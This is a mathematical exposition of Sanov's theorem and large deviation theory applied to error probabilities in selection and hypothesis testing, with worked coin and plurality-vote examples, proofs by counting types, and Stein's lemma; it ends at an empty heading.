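# Sanov's theorem and the probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis from sampled data

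## Samples, empirical distributions and selection errors

Sanov's theorem describes how likely a random sample is to differ greatly from the distribution it was drawn from. It belongs to large deviation theory, the study of events whose probability shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows. The theorem applies when someone must use a finite sample to choose among a few options, such as which hypothesis is true or which of two AI systems answers more questions correctly. Any finite sample can point to a wrong option by chance. Under fairly mild conditions, the probability of this falls exponentially with the sample size, and the theorem gives the rate.

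### Samples and their frequencies

A random source has finitely many possible outcomes, and p(x) is the probability of outcome x. Someone observes the source n times. The observations are independent and identically distributed if each follows the same distribution p and none affects any other. Repeated tosses of one coin meet both conditions, but daily temperatures are not independent, since warm days tend to follow warm days.

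The empirical distribution of a sample, which information theorists also call its type, lists the fraction of observations with each possible outcome. *Information Theory and Statistics*, a chapter of Cover and Thomas's textbook (2006), gives the example 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, whose type is three fifths ones, one fifth twos and one fifth threes. The type doesn't record the order of the observations. Twenty sequences of length five share this type, and independent draws from the distribution p produce each with the same probability, so the order gives no information about p.

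By the law of large numbers, the empirical distribution converges to p as n grows. *Large deviations*, an encyclopedia entry by Comets, notes that the law shows that the probability of a sample average far from its expected value goes to zero, but not how fast. Anyone working with a finite sample needs to know that rate.

### The running example and its error set

Suppose one draw from a source gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. An observer who does not know these probabilities takes n draws and picks the answer that came up most often, a rule known as the plurality vote. How likely is the observer to miss the right choice, A?

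A selection rule is any fixed procedure that turns an empirical distribution into a choice. Its error set contains the empirical distributions for which it picks a wrong option. In the running example, the error set contains every empirical distribution q in which q(B) or q(C) is at least as large as q(A). Counting ties as errors is a convention that doesn't change any of the rates of decay.

Three fractions that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for a sample in which all draws gave the same answer, and the closer a point lies to a corner, the larger the share of that answer. Ten draws allow 66 different empirical distributions:

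```
                 all A
                   o
                  o o
                 o o o
                o o o o
               o o o o o
              = o P o o =
             x x = o = x x
            x x x x x x x x
           x x x x x x x x x
          x x x x x x x x x x
         x x x x x x x x x x x
     all B                   all C
```

A has the most draws at the points marked "o", shares the lead at "=", and loses at "x". P marks the true distribution, which corresponds to five A's, three B's and two C's, so A leads there. A wins outright at only 20 of the 66 points, but this does not make an error likely, because the points have very unequal probabilities. As n grows, nearly all of the probability is concentrated near P.

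More draws make the grid finer but do not move the regions. A wins in a four-sided region whose corners are the all-A corner, the midpoints of the two sides that meet there, and the centre of the triangle. The error set is the rest of the triangle. Two straight lines separate it from A's region, one where A ties with B and one where A ties with C. Cover and Thomas treat conditions of this kind as conditions on an average score. If each B scores 1, each A scores −1 and each C scores 0, then B is at least as frequent as A exactly when the average score is at least 0. The distributions that satisfy such an inequality fill one side of a straight line, so the error set consists of two overlapping pieces, one for B and one for C.

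The chance of an error depends on how far these pieces lie from P. Straight-line distance on the triangle is the wrong measure, because deviations of equal length in different directions are not equally probable.

### Relative entropy

The right measure is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes x, ln is the natural logarithm, and an outcome with q(x) = 0 contributes zero. The true distribution is p, and q is the distribution that the sample resembles. The probability that n draws from p look like q is roughly e^(−nD(q‖p)), so D(q‖p) is the exponential rate at which this probability falls per observation.

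Cover and Thomas use a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 and ask how often it would show heads three quarters of the time. With q = (3/4, 1/4) and p = (1/3, 2/3), heads first,

D(q‖p) = 0.75 ln(0.75 / 0.333) + 0.25 ln(0.25 / 0.667) = 0.608 − 0.245 = 0.363.

(Their book takes logarithms to base 2, which turns the same quantity into 0.524 bits, and it writes Q for the true distribution.)

A coin with a heads probability of 3/4 is about 1,420 times as likely as the 1/3 coin to produce a particular sequence of 20 tosses with 15 heads. This factor is e^(20 × 0.363). In general, a sequence of n independent draws with empirical distribution q is exactly e^(nD(q‖p)) times as probable under q as under p.

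The second term in the coin calculation is negative, but the total, D(q‖p), can never be. This follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p(x)/q(x), multiplying by q(x) and summing over the outcomes with q(x) > 0 gives −D(q‖p) on the left. The right side is the sum of p(x) minus the sum of q(x) over those outcomes, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. So D(q‖p) ≥ 0, with equality only when q and p are the same distribution.

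Relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of its arguments matters. If the true distribution p gives heads a probability of 3/4 and the sample distribution q has one third heads, then D(q‖p) = 0.384, while D(p‖q) = 0.363. The difference is small here but can be infinite. Shalizi (2019), in *Information Theory and Large Deviations in the Foundations of Statistics*, uses the infinite case to explain why the true distribution goes second. An outcome that p allows but q leaves out drops out of the sum, so D(q‖p) stays finite, but if q includes an outcome that p forbids, D(q‖p) is infinite because no sample from p can contain that outcome. For example, a fair coin lands heads on all n tosses with probability (1/2)^n, which corresponds to a relative entropy of ln 2 per toss, but a two-headed coin can never produce a sample that is half tails, so the relative entropy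 is infinite.

### What exponential decay means

A probability P(n) decays exponentially with rate I when

−(1/n) ln P(n) → I as n → ∞, with I greater than zero.

When P(n) is the probability of picking a wrong option, I is the error exponent. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) writes the relation as P(n) = e^(−nI + o(n)), where o(n) is a correction that becomes negligible relative to n. In the long run, each further observation multiplies the probability by about e^(−I), so about ln(10)/I further observations cut it by a factor of ten. At a rate of 0.363, that takes a little more than six tosses.

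The corrections can still be large when n is small. The 1/3 coin gives at least 15 heads in 20 tosses with probability 0.00017, while the exponential alone, e^(−20 × 0.363), is 0.0007, about four times as large. If P(n) is the exact probability of at least three quarters heads in n tosses, −(1/n) ln P(n) is 0.435 for 20 tosses, 0.385 for 100 and 0.366 for 1,000, so it approaches 0.363 rather slowly. The exponent is useful for comparing how fast different errors become less likely as n grows, but on its own it gives a poor estimate of the probability of an error at n = 20.

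### Learning the order before the values

An estimated mean improves much more slowly. Its typical error, the standard error, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so one more correct decimal digit requires a hundred times as much data.

An observer tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 and guesses that whichever side comes up more often is the more likely one. After 101 tosses, the standard error of the observed fraction of heads is 4.9 percentage points, and the guess is wrong with probability 0.021. After 1,001 tosses, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, but the probability of a wrong guess is only about 8 in 100 billion. The observer is then almost certain to identify the more likely side, but could hardly tell a heads probability of 0.60 from one of 0.61.

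The two speeds come from the same noise. The estimate gets the order right as long as it stays on the correct side of 0.5, which is 0.1 away from the true value. That gap is about 2 standard errors after 101 tosses and 6.5 after 1,001. In standard errors, the gap grows like √n. The probability of a deviation of z standard errors falls roughly like e^(−z²/2), so the probability of getting the order wrong falls roughly exponentially in n. If the coin is fair, the gap is zero, and more tosses cannot show which side is more likely because neither is.

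Engineers who compare designs by simulation use a method called ordinal optimization. The entry *Ordinal Optimization* (2013) in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science says the method exploits the fact that ranking noisy measurements correctly is much easier than estimating them precisely. Glynn and Juneja (2018), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, trace this observation to Ho and colleagues in 1992, who were working on systems such as queues, communication networks and factories. The procedure is to simulate every design n times and choose the one with the best sample mean. In 1996 Dai used large deviation theory to show, in a fairly general setting, that the probability of a false selection decays exponentially as n grows.

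Dai's result requires the measurements to be light-tailed, meaning that the average of e^(hX), for a measurement X, is finite for all h close enough to zero. In other words, extreme values must be rare enough that a single one seldom decides the comparison. Sources with finitely many outcomes, like the coins and the three answers above, always satisfy this condition.

### From Cramér to Sanov

The mathematical theory started in insurance. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, published in French in 1938 and translated by Hugo Touchette in 2018, the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér studied the probability that a sum of n random claims exceeds its expected value by an amount proportional to n. The central limit theorem, by which such sums approximately follow a normal curve, describes smaller deviations, of order √n. Cramér later recalled that for risk problems he needed to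 know the size of the error in the normal approximation.

Cramér's answer was a probability of the form e^(−αn)/√n, times a factor that tends to a constant, and he showed how to calculate α. He also noted that the normal curve generally gives the wrong α. For the 1/3 coin and three quarters heads, it gives 0.391 instead of 0.363, which makes the probability after 1,000 tosses too small by a factor of more than a trillion.

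Cramér's theorem did not strictly cover that coin, because besides light tails he assumed that the distribution has a continuous part, which excludes every source with finitely many outcomes. Chernoff (1952), in *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis*, removed this restriction. He wanted to compare tests that decide between two hypotheses, and he began with a coin whose heads probability is either 0.4 or 0.5. The normal curve gives reliable error probabilities for 400 tosses but is useless for a million, where the expected numbers of heads under the two hypotheses are 200 standard deviations apart. Chernoff showed that the probability that the average of n observations lies at a value a, or farther from the mean in the same direction, behaves roughly like m^n. Here m is the smallest expected value of e^(t(X−a)) over all t, where X is a single observation. For the 1/3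 coin and a = 3/4, m is 0.696, which is e^(−0.363).

Chernoff told Bather in an interview, *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (1996), that he had worked this out without knowing Cramér's paper, though his published article cites it. As far as he knew, his work was the first application of large deviations to statistics. He also said that the short argument behind what is now called the "Chernoff bound" was Herman Rubin's. He had left Rubin's name out of the published version because the step looked trivial, and he regretted it.

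Cramér and Chernoff studied a single average. Sanov (1957), in *On the probability of large deviations of random magnitudes*, a paper in Russian, studied the whole empirical distribution. According to Burenev and colleagues, he started from the exact formula for the probability of each possible list of counts, approximated its factorials, and arrived at e^(−nD(q‖p)). Ludwig Boltzmann had done the same calculation 80 years earlier for the fractions of gas particles at each energy level. Sanov's extension is useful for selection problems. In the running example, A can lose to B or to C, so the winner can always be determined from the empirical distribution but not from any single average.

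## Sanov's theorem and its proof by counting

Let a source have k possible outcomes, each with positive probability under the true distribution p. Let E be a set of distributions on those outcomes, such as the error set of a selection rule, and let P(n) be the probability that n independent draws have an empirical distribution in E. Sanov's theorem is a pair of bounds on how fast P(n) decays:

inf { D(q‖p) : q in E } ≤ lim inf −(1/n) ln P(n)

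lim sup −(1/n) ln P(n) ≤ inf { D(q‖p) : q in the interior of E }

The infimum of a set is its greatest lower bound, which is the smallest value if there is one and otherwise the value that the set approaches from above. The lim inf and lim sup are the lowest and highest values that a sequence gets arbitrarily close to infinitely often, and they are equal when the sequence converges. The top line gives the upper bound on P(n), and the bottom line gives the lower bound.

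If the two infima agree, −(1/n) ln P(n) converges to their common value. The error exponent is then the relative entropy between p and the nearest distribution in E or on its boundary. That nearest distribution is the information projection of p onto E.

### What the interior and the closure do

A distribution q is in the interior of E if every distribution close enough to q is also in E. The closure of E consists of E and all the points its members approach. General versions of the theorem take the infimum over the closure in the upper bound, but Dembo and Zeitouni (1991) point out in *Large Deviations and Applications* that this is unnecessary for a source with finitely many outcomes. When p gives every outcome positive probability, D(q‖p) varies continuously with q, so taking the closure leaves the infimum unchanged and only guarantees that some distribution attains it. This is also why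 the treatment of ties did not affect the rates in the running example, where the error set has the same infimum with or without its tie lines.

The interior matters more, because the lower bound can fail without it. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) considers the set E of distributions whose probabilities are all irrational. The frequencies in a sample of n are whole numbers divided by n, so they are never in E, and P(n) = 0 for all n. Yet some members of E are arbitrarily close to p, so the infimum over E is zero. If the lower bound used E itself, it would rule out exponential decay for an event that never happens. But the interior of E is empty, because there are distributions with rational probabilities arbitrarily close to each member of E. The infimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the lower bound allows P(n) to be zero.

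Suppose E contains only q, the distribution with half heads and half tails. The observed frequencies in n coin tosses can equal q only if n is even, and the probability P(n) that they do then decays at the rate D(q‖p). When n is odd, P(n) is zero. So −(1/n) ln P(n) approaches D(q‖p) over even n but is infinite for every odd n, and therefore has no limit.

Error sets in practice seldom look like this. Dembo and Zeitouni's exercises give the sufficient condition that every point of E is a limit of interior points. The running example's error set meets this condition because it consists of two solid, straight-edged pieces of the triangle.

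### Counting the samples of one type

The proof groups the possible samples by type and counts them. In *The Method of Types* (1998), Csiszár notes that Boltzmann and later Schrödinger used this kind of counting, and that Schrödinger's paper had until recently been unknown outside physics. He credits his research group, which included János Körner and Katalin Marton, with turning it into a general method in the 1970s.

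The number of types grows only like a power of n, while the number of sequences grows exponentially. Each of the k counts is a whole number between 0 and n, so there are at most (n+1)^k types. Since the counts must add up to n, the first k−1 determine the last, which lowers the bound to (n+1)^(k−1). For ten draws with three outcomes, these bounds are 1,331 and 121, and there are actually 66 types and 59,049 possible sequences.

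All sequences of one type have the same probability. If a sequence has type q, outcome x occurs nq(x) times in it, so its probability under p is

∏ p(x)^(nq(x)) = exp( n Σ q(x) ln p(x) ) = exp( −n [ H(q) + D(q‖p) ] )

Here H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) is the entropy of q, which measures how evenly q spreads its probability. The last step holds because the ln q(x) terms cancel in H(q) + D(q‖p), leaving −Σ q(x) ln p(x).

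It remains to count the sequences of type q. To avoid working with factorials, suppose that the draws came from q instead of p. Then D(q‖q) = 0, so each sequence of type q has probability e^(−nH(q)). These probabilities sum to at most 1, so there are at most e^(nH(q)) such sequences.

For a bound in the other direction, note that when the draws come from q, no type is more probable than q itself. To see this, compare q with another type r. The number of sequences of a given type is n! divided by the factorials of its counts, so the probability of type q divided by that of type r is

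∏ [ (nr(x))! / (nq(x))! ] · q(x)^(n(q(x) − r(x)))

For whole numbers m and l, m!/l! is at least l^(m−l). With m = nr(x) and l = nq(x), each factor is at least n^(n(r(x) − q(x))). The exponents add up to zero because q and r both sum to one, so the whole product is at least 1. (If r contains an outcome that q excludes, draws from q never produce type r and there is nothing to prove.)

Under q, the probabilities of all the types sum to 1, there are at most (n+1)^k types, and type q is the most probable. Type q therefore has probability at least 1/(n+1)^k, and the number of sequences of type q lies between e^(nH(q))/(n+1)^k and e^(nH(q)).

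Multiplying this number by the probability of each sequence under p cancels the entropy:

e^(−nD(q‖p)) / (n+1)^k ≤ probability of type q under p ≤ e^(−nD(q‖p))

Each sequence is extremely improbable, but a great many sequences share its type, and D(q‖p) measures what is left after these two effects offset each other. *Some Bad (Heuristic) Combinatorial Large Deviations Arguments* (2026) derives the same exponent in a few lines using Stirling's approximation to the factorials, but it does not bound the error, whereas the inequalities above hold for every n.

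### From one type to a whole set

P(n) is the sum of the probabilities of all the types in E. Let Dₙ be the smallest value of D(q‖p) among the types that are possible with n draws and lie in E. The sum has at most (n+1)^k terms, none larger than e^(−nDₙ), and it is at least as large as any one of its terms. Hence

e^(−nDₙ) / (n+1)^k ≤ P(n) ≤ (n+1)^k e^(−nDₙ)

After taking logarithms and dividing by n, the two sides differ from −Dₙ by only k ln(n+1)/n, which tends to zero. A sum of m positive terms lies between its largest term and m times that term, so the largest term determines the exponential rate as long as (ln m)/n tends to zero. The proof groups sequences by type to meet this condition. A sum over individual sequences would not meet it, because it could have as many as kⁿ terms, and (ln kⁿ)/n equals ln k for every n.

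It remains to replace Dₙ, which involves only the possible types, with an infimum over E. The types in E are only some of its members, so Dₙ is never smaller than the infimum over E, which gives the upper bound of the theorem. For the lower bound, let q be any point in the interior of E. Rounding its probabilities to multiples of 1/n gives a type within about 1/n of q in each coordinate. Since E contains everything close enough to q, it contains this type once n is large enough. As n grows, the relative entropies of these types approach D(q‖p) by continuity, so the limit superior of Dₙ is at most D(q‖p). This holds for every q in the interior, which gives the lower bound. This step fails for the irrational set because rounding always gives a type outside it.

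### A check with 20 coin tosses

The coin with a heads probability of 1/3 lets one check each step. For 15 heads in 20 tosses, q = (3/4, 1/4), H(q) = 0.562 and D(q‖p) = 0.363. Each sequence with 15 heads has probability (1/3)^15 × (2/3)^5, or about 9.18 in a billion, and e^(−20 × (0.562 + 0.363)) gives the same number up to rounding. With two outcomes there are exactly n + 1 = 21 types, so the bounds for a single type differ by a factor of 21:

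| Quantity | Lower bound | Exact value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sequences with 15 heads | 3,650 | 15,504 | 76,600 |
| Probability of exactly 15 heads | 0.000033 | 0.000142 | 0.000703 |

The event "at least 15 heads" contains six types, and exactly 15 heads accounts for 85% of its probability. As n grows, the largest term's share approaches 5/6 rather than 1, because near three quarters heads, each additional head makes a result about one sixth as likely. The largest term still determines the exponent, since the logarithm of a constant factor goes to zero when divided by n.

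For the event "at least three quarters heads", the bounds on P(n) also place −(1/n) ln P(n) within ln(n+1)/n of 0.363. This range is 0.211 to 0.515 for 20 tosses, 0.317 to 0.409 for 100, and 0.356 to 0.370 for 1,000. The exact values of 0.435, 0.385 and 0.366 lie within these ranges. They are also all above 0.363, which the bounds so far do not explain.

### Sample means and exponential tilting

Cramér's theorem about averages is a special case of Sanov's theorem when there are finitely many outcomes. Give each outcome x a score f(x). The average score of a sample is Σ q(x)f(x), where q is its empirical distribution, so the average reaches a threshold a exactly when q lies in the half-space of distributions with Σ q(x)f(x) ≥ a. If a lies above the true mean but not above the highest score, the probability of such an average decays at the rate

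I(a) = min { D(q‖p) : Σ q(x)f(x) ≥ a }

*Sanov's Theorem* (Weissman, Diamandis and colleagues, 2018) shows that raising a moves the edge of the half-space away from p and shrinks the region beyond it, so the exponent grows. For the fraction of heads from a fair coin, the exponent is zero up to a = 1/2, rises to ln 2 at a = 1, and is infinite beyond that, because n tosses cannot give more than n heads.

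The minimisation has an explicit solution. For any number t, define

qₜ(x) = p(x) e^(t f(x)) / M(t), where M(t) = Σ p(x) e^(t f(x))

This operation is called exponential tilting. A positive t shifts probability towards outcomes with high scores, and dividing by M(t) makes the total one again. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, uses an identity that shows why the minimiser must have this form. For any distribution r,

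D(r‖p) = D(r‖qₜ) + t Σ r(x)f(x) − ln M(t)

To check it, write ln(r/p) as ln(r/qₜ) + ln(qₜ/p), note that ln(qₜ/p) equals t f(x) − ln M(t), and average over r.

Now let r be any distribution in the half-space and let t be zero or more. The term D(r‖qₜ) is never negative and the mean score of r is at least a, so D(r‖p) ≥ ta − ln M(t). Equality holds if r is qₜ itself and qₜ has mean score exactly a. Such a t exists whenever a lies between the true mean and the highest score, because the mean score of qₜ rises continuously from the first to the second as t goes from zero to infinity. The tilted distribution with mean a is therefore the information projection, and

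I(a) = ta − ln M(t)

at that t, which is also the largest value the right-hand side takes over all t ≥ 0. The number m in Chernoff's version of the theorem is e^(−I(a)). At the highest score itself no finite t is enough, but the exponent is then simply −ln of the probability of getting that score in one draw.

With two outcomes there is nothing to choose, since only one coin has a heads probability of 3/4. The running example has three, and the error set includes the half-space where B gets at least as many draws as A. With the same scores as before (1 for B, −1 for A and 0 for C), the threshold is a = 0. Tilting multiplies B's probability of 0.3 by e^t and A's probability of 0.5 by e^(−t), so the two become equal when e^(2t) = 5/3, or t = 0.255. Before rescaling, the weights are 0.387 for A, 0.387 for B and 0.2 for C. They add up to 0.9746, so the information projection is

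A: 0.397, B: 0.397, C: 0.205

and the exponent is −ln 0.9746 = 0.0257. One might have guessed that the cheapest tie leaves C alone and gives A and B 0.4 each. The relative entropy of that distribution is 0.0258, very slightly more. The cheapest tie raises C's share a little, because some of the draws that A loses go to C. The information projection also describes what samples tend to look like when the error has happened, a fact with its own proof.

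Cramér derived his exponent by tilting the distribution so that the rare value a became its mean, rather than by minimising relative entropy. He applied a refined central limit theorem to the tilted distribution, because normal approximations work well near the mean, and then converted the result back to the original distribution. His exponent α is the same expression, ta − ln M(t), in different notation. In his notes to the translation, Touchette calls this reweighting the Esscher transform, after a 1932 paper on insurance risk.

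### Why convex sets need no polynomial factor

The upper bound on P(n) contains the factor (n+1)^k, which affects finite samples even though it has no influence on the exponent. For a half-space, a short argument avoids it. *Large Deviations for IID Sequences* starts from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its expected value. Let S be the total score of n draws and let t ≥ 0. Whenever the average score is at least a, e^(t(S − na)) is at least 1. Its expected value is a product of n equal factors, because the draws are independent, so

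P(n) ≤ ( e^(−ta) M(t) )ⁿ

and the best choice of t makes the right side e^(−nI(a)). This is the Chernoff bound, the step that Rubin supplied.

The same clean bound holds for every convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. Yu's proof, which he bases on work by Csiszár, uses no counting. Suppose that P(n) is positive, and let R be the joint distribution of the n draws given that their empirical distribution lies in E. Write pⁿ for the joint distribution of n independent draws from p. Conditioning removes the sequences outside the event and divides the probabilities of the others by P(n). The ratio of R to pⁿ is therefore 1/P(n) on every remaining sequence, and

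D(R‖pⁿ) = −ln P(n)

Let r be the distribution of a single draw under R. It is the same for all n draws, because the event depends only on how often each outcome occurs and not on the order. Replacing R with n independent draws from r loses information about how conditioning has linked the draws, and the relative entropy can only go down:

D(R‖pⁿ) = D(R‖rⁿ) + n D(r‖p) ≥ n D(r‖p)

Convexity comes in at the last step. The distribution r is the average of the empirical distributions that occur under R. All of these lie in E, so their average does too if E is convex. Therefore D(r‖p) is at least the infimum over E, and

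P(n) ≤ e^(−n inf D(q‖p)), with the infimum over q in E

for every n. This explains the coin. "At least three quarters heads" is a convex set, so −(1/n) ln P(n) can never fall below 0.363 when n is finite.

Csiszár's *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) treats convex sets in much greater generality, and also covers the distribution of the draws given that the event has occurred. *Asymptotic quantification of entanglement with a single copy* (2024) applies the finite-sample bound in quantum information theory, with the factor (n+1)^(k−1) for general sets and without that factor for convex ones. Some writers call this bound, rather than the limit, "Sanov's theorem".

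The error set of the running example is not convex. A sample that is half A and half B counts as an error, and so does one that is half A and half C, but their average is half A, a quarter B and a quarter C, so A wins. The error set is the union of two convex pieces, though, and the bound without the power of n holds for each. The probability of error is therefore at most the sum of the two bounds, which is at most twice the larger. For a plurality vote among k answers, the error set is a union of k − 1 convex pieces, one for each wrong answer, so a factor of k − 1 replaces the power of n.

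### Infinitely many outcomes

Counting fails when a source has infinitely many possible outcomes, because even a single draw can then have infinitely many types. Csiszár (2006), in *A simple proof of Sanov's theorem*, avoids this problem by dividing the outcome space into finitely many cells. The cell probabilities under q and p give an ordinary relative entropy for each partition, and he defines D(q‖p) as the supremum of these values over all such partitions. Refining a partition never lowers the value, and *A proof of Sanov's Theorem via discretizations* (2021) bases its proof on the convergence of the discretised values to the full relative entropy.

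The theorem then keeps its form but needs a definition of closeness. In Csiszár's version, q is in the interior of E if, for some finite partition and some tolerance, E contains every distribution whose cell probabilities match those of q within the tolerance. The proof applies the two counting results to the finitely many cell labels, then refines the partition. Most of the work is showing that this refinement recovers the full exponent.

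The upper bound now needs the closure. Let p be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and let E contain every distribution that puts all its probability on finitely many points. Every sample has an empirical distribution in E, so P(n) = 1. But p gives any finite set of points probability zero, so D(q‖p) is infinite for each q in E, and an upper bound without the closure would make P(n) zero. The closure contains p, because a distribution on finitely many points can match p's probabilities on any finite list of cells. The infimum of D(q‖p) over the closure is therefore zero, which is the correct exponent for P(n) = 1.

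The clean bound for convex sets also requires slightly more than convexity. Yu assumes that the sets are "completely convex", which means they contain averages over infinite families of their members as well as averages of finitely many. Sets defined by a limit on a mean score have this property.

For the empirical distribution, the extended theorem requires independent draws from one fixed distribution but no condition on the tails. *Large Deviations for IID Sequences* shows why by deriving Sanov's theorem from Cramér's, the reverse of the route above. The derivation describes a distribution through the averages of bounded functions, and M(t) is always finite for a bounded function. Results about averages of unbounded measurements still require light tails. A single observation, however extreme, changes the frequency of any cell by at most 1/n. But if its value is of order n, it shifts the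 sample mean by an amount that does not shrink as n grows, so choosing by the sample mean can give the wrong option even when the empirical distribution is very close to p.

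## Choosing between two known distributions

Suppose n independent draws came from one of two distributions, p₀ or p₁, and an observer who knows both must decide which. For example, a coin may be fair, or it may be biased to land heads with probability 0.6. A false alarm is choosing p₁ when the draws came from p₀ (calling a fair coin biased), and a miss is choosing p₀ when they came from p₁. Unless otherwise stated, both distributions give every outcome positive probability.

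### The likelihood-ratio rule

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed sequence under p₁ divided by its probability under p₀. Because the draws are independent, it is a product with one factor per draw. Grouping the factors by outcome shows that it depends only on the empirical distribution q:

likelihood ratio = exp( n L(q) ), where L(q) = Σ q(x) ln( p₁(x) / p₀(x) ) = D(q‖p₀) − D(q‖p₁)

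The likelihood-ratio rule chooses p₁ when the average log-likelihood ratio L(q) is at least some threshold γ. L(q) equals the difference of relative entropies D(q‖p₀) − D(q‖p₁), in which the terms with ln q cancel, so L is linear in q and the boundary L(q) = γ is a hyperplane. For three outcomes the boundary is a straight line across the triangle, and for a coin it is a single fraction of heads. When γ = 0, the rule chooses the hypothesis with the smaller relative entropy, and the two relative entropies are equal on the boundary, much as distances to two points are equal on their perpendicular bisector.

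For the coin, each head adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to the log-likelihood ratio and each tail subtracts 0.223. The ratio is zero when the fraction of heads is 0.223/(0.182 + 0.223), or about 0.550.

No other rule can reduce both errors at once. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and Tulsiani proves it in a few lines. Let T be 1 on the sequences where the likelihood-ratio rule chooses p₁ and 0 elsewhere, let T′ describe any other rule, and let Δ = e^(nγ). On every sequence,

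(T − T′) (p₁ⁿ − Δ p₀ⁿ) ≥ 0

because T is 1 exactly where the second factor is not negative. Write α and β for the false-alarm and miss probabilities of the likelihood-ratio rule, and α′ and β′ for those of the other rule. Summing over all sequences gives β′ − β ≥ Δ(α − α′), so a rule with fewer false alarms must have more misses.

### Projecting both hypotheses onto the boundary

A false alarm happens when a sample from p₀ lands on the far side of the hyperplane, and a miss when a sample from p₁ does. Sanov's theorem gives an exponent for each:

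E₀ = min { D(q‖p₀) : L(q) ≥ γ } for false alarms

E₁ = min { D(q‖p₁) : L(q) ≤ γ } for misses

Since L equals −D(p₀‖p₁) at p₀ and D(p₁‖p₀) at p₁, any threshold γ between these values puts p₀ and p₁ on opposite sides. If γ is outside that range, the rule eventually makes the same choice whichever hypothesis is true, and one error exponent is zero.

Exponential tilting solves both problems. The score is now ln(p₁/p₀), and tilting p₀ by a multiple λ of it gives

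q_λ(x) = p₀(x)^(1−λ) p₁(x)^λ / M(λ), where M(λ) = Σ p₀(x)^(1−λ) p₁(x)^λ

Tilting p₁ toward p₀ produces the same family in reverse. As λ goes from 0 to 1, q_λ moves from p₀ to p₁ and L(q_λ) rises steadily, so exactly one member lies on the boundary. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021), in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, use the fact that this distribution is the information projection of both hypotheses. The exponents are therefore E₀ = λγ − ln M(λ) and E₁ = E₀ − γ.

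Moving the boundary improves one exponent at the expense of the other. For the coin:

| Fraction of heads at the boundary | False-alarm exponent E₀ | Miss exponent E₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0.0204 |
| 0.525 | 0.0013 | 0.0115 |
| 0.5503 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |
| 0.575 | 0.0113 | 0.0013 |
| 0.600 | 0.0201 | 0 |

### Hoeffding's trade-off

Wassily Hoeffding's 1965 work on tests for finitely many outcomes leads to another description of this curve. If the false-alarm exponent must be at least E₀, the best possible miss exponent is

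E₁(E₀) = min { D(q‖p₁) : D(q‖p₀) ≤ E₀ }

The counting bounds show why no rule can do better. If a type q has D(q‖p₀) slightly below E₀, its probability under p₀ is at least e^(−nD(q‖p₀))/(n+1)^k. For large n, this exceeds the allowed false-alarm probability by enough that the rule must choose p₀ on at least half the sequences of that type. These sequences are all equally likely under p₁, as they are under p₀, so the rule misses at least half the time when p₁ produces that type. Dembo and Zeitouni base their proof of optimality on this argument.

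The formula also suggests choosing p₀ whenever D(q‖p₀) is below a threshold, a rule that does not use p₁. The boundary of this rule surrounds p₀. At a matching threshold, it touches the hyperplane at q_λ, its nearest point to p₁, so both rules have the same exponents. Not knowing the alternative therefore does not worsen the exponents, although it can still increase the error probability in a finite sample.

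### Stein's lemma

Scientists often fix the false-alarm probability at some level ε, such as 5%, and make the miss probability as small as they can. By Stein's lemma, the best exponent for the miss probability is D(p₀‖p₁) for any ε between 0 and 1. In a miss, the true distribution is p₁ but the sample has to look like p₀, so p₁ comes second in the divergence, as usual.

The rule reaches this exponent if γ is set slightly above −D(p₀‖p₁). If p₀ is true, L(q) converges to −D(p₀‖p₁) by the law of large numbers. This limit is below the threshold, so the false-alarm probability goes to zero. Each sequence for which the rule chooses p₀ has a probability under p₁ that is less than e^(nγ) times its probability under p₀. Summing over these sequences shows that the miss probability is at most e^(nγ), and γ can be arbitrarily close to −D(p₀‖p₁).

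For the converse, any rule that meets a limit of ε, whether 5% or another value, must choose p₀ on a set of sequences whose total probability under p₀ is at least 1 − ε. For any δ > 0, nearly all of the probability under p₀ is on sequences with L(q) ≥ −D(p₀‖p₁) − δ. Each of these sequences has a probability under p₁ at least e^(−n(D(p₀‖p₁)+δ)) times its probability under p₀. The miss probability is therefore at least this exponential times a constant close to 1 − ε, and δ can be arbitrarily small.

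Grootveld, Chen and Gandikota (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems*, show that Hoeffding's rule also reaches Stein's exponent if its threshold shrinks like (ln n)/n, because every distribution in the small region it then accepts around p₀ has nearly the same relative entropy to p₁ as p₀ does. They also treat the case where an outcome has positive probability under p₀ but zero under p₁. D(p₀‖p₁) is then infinite, and the miss probability is exactly zero for large n.

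The lemma is probably misnamed. A footnote in Tel Aviv University's *Large and moderate deviations* (2015) quotes Don Johnson's account that Chernoff derived the result himself. A reviewer thought that Charles Stein had already proved it in a technical report, and Chernoff added the reference without checking. Stein later denied having proved it.

For the coin, D(p₀‖p₁) = 0.0204. With false alarms held to at most 5%, the decay rate of the miss probability β, −(1/n) ln β, approaches this value slowly. It is 0.0136 after 1,000 tosses and only 0.0176 after 10,000. Convergence is slow because the fraction of heads required to call the coin biased must be above 0.5 to limit false alarms, and its distance from 0.5 shrinks only like 1/√n. With 1,000 tosses, the observer calls the coin biased at 527 heads or more, and β is about 1.3 in a million, compared with 1.4 in a billion for e^(−1,000 × 0.0204).

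### Chernoff information and prior probabilities

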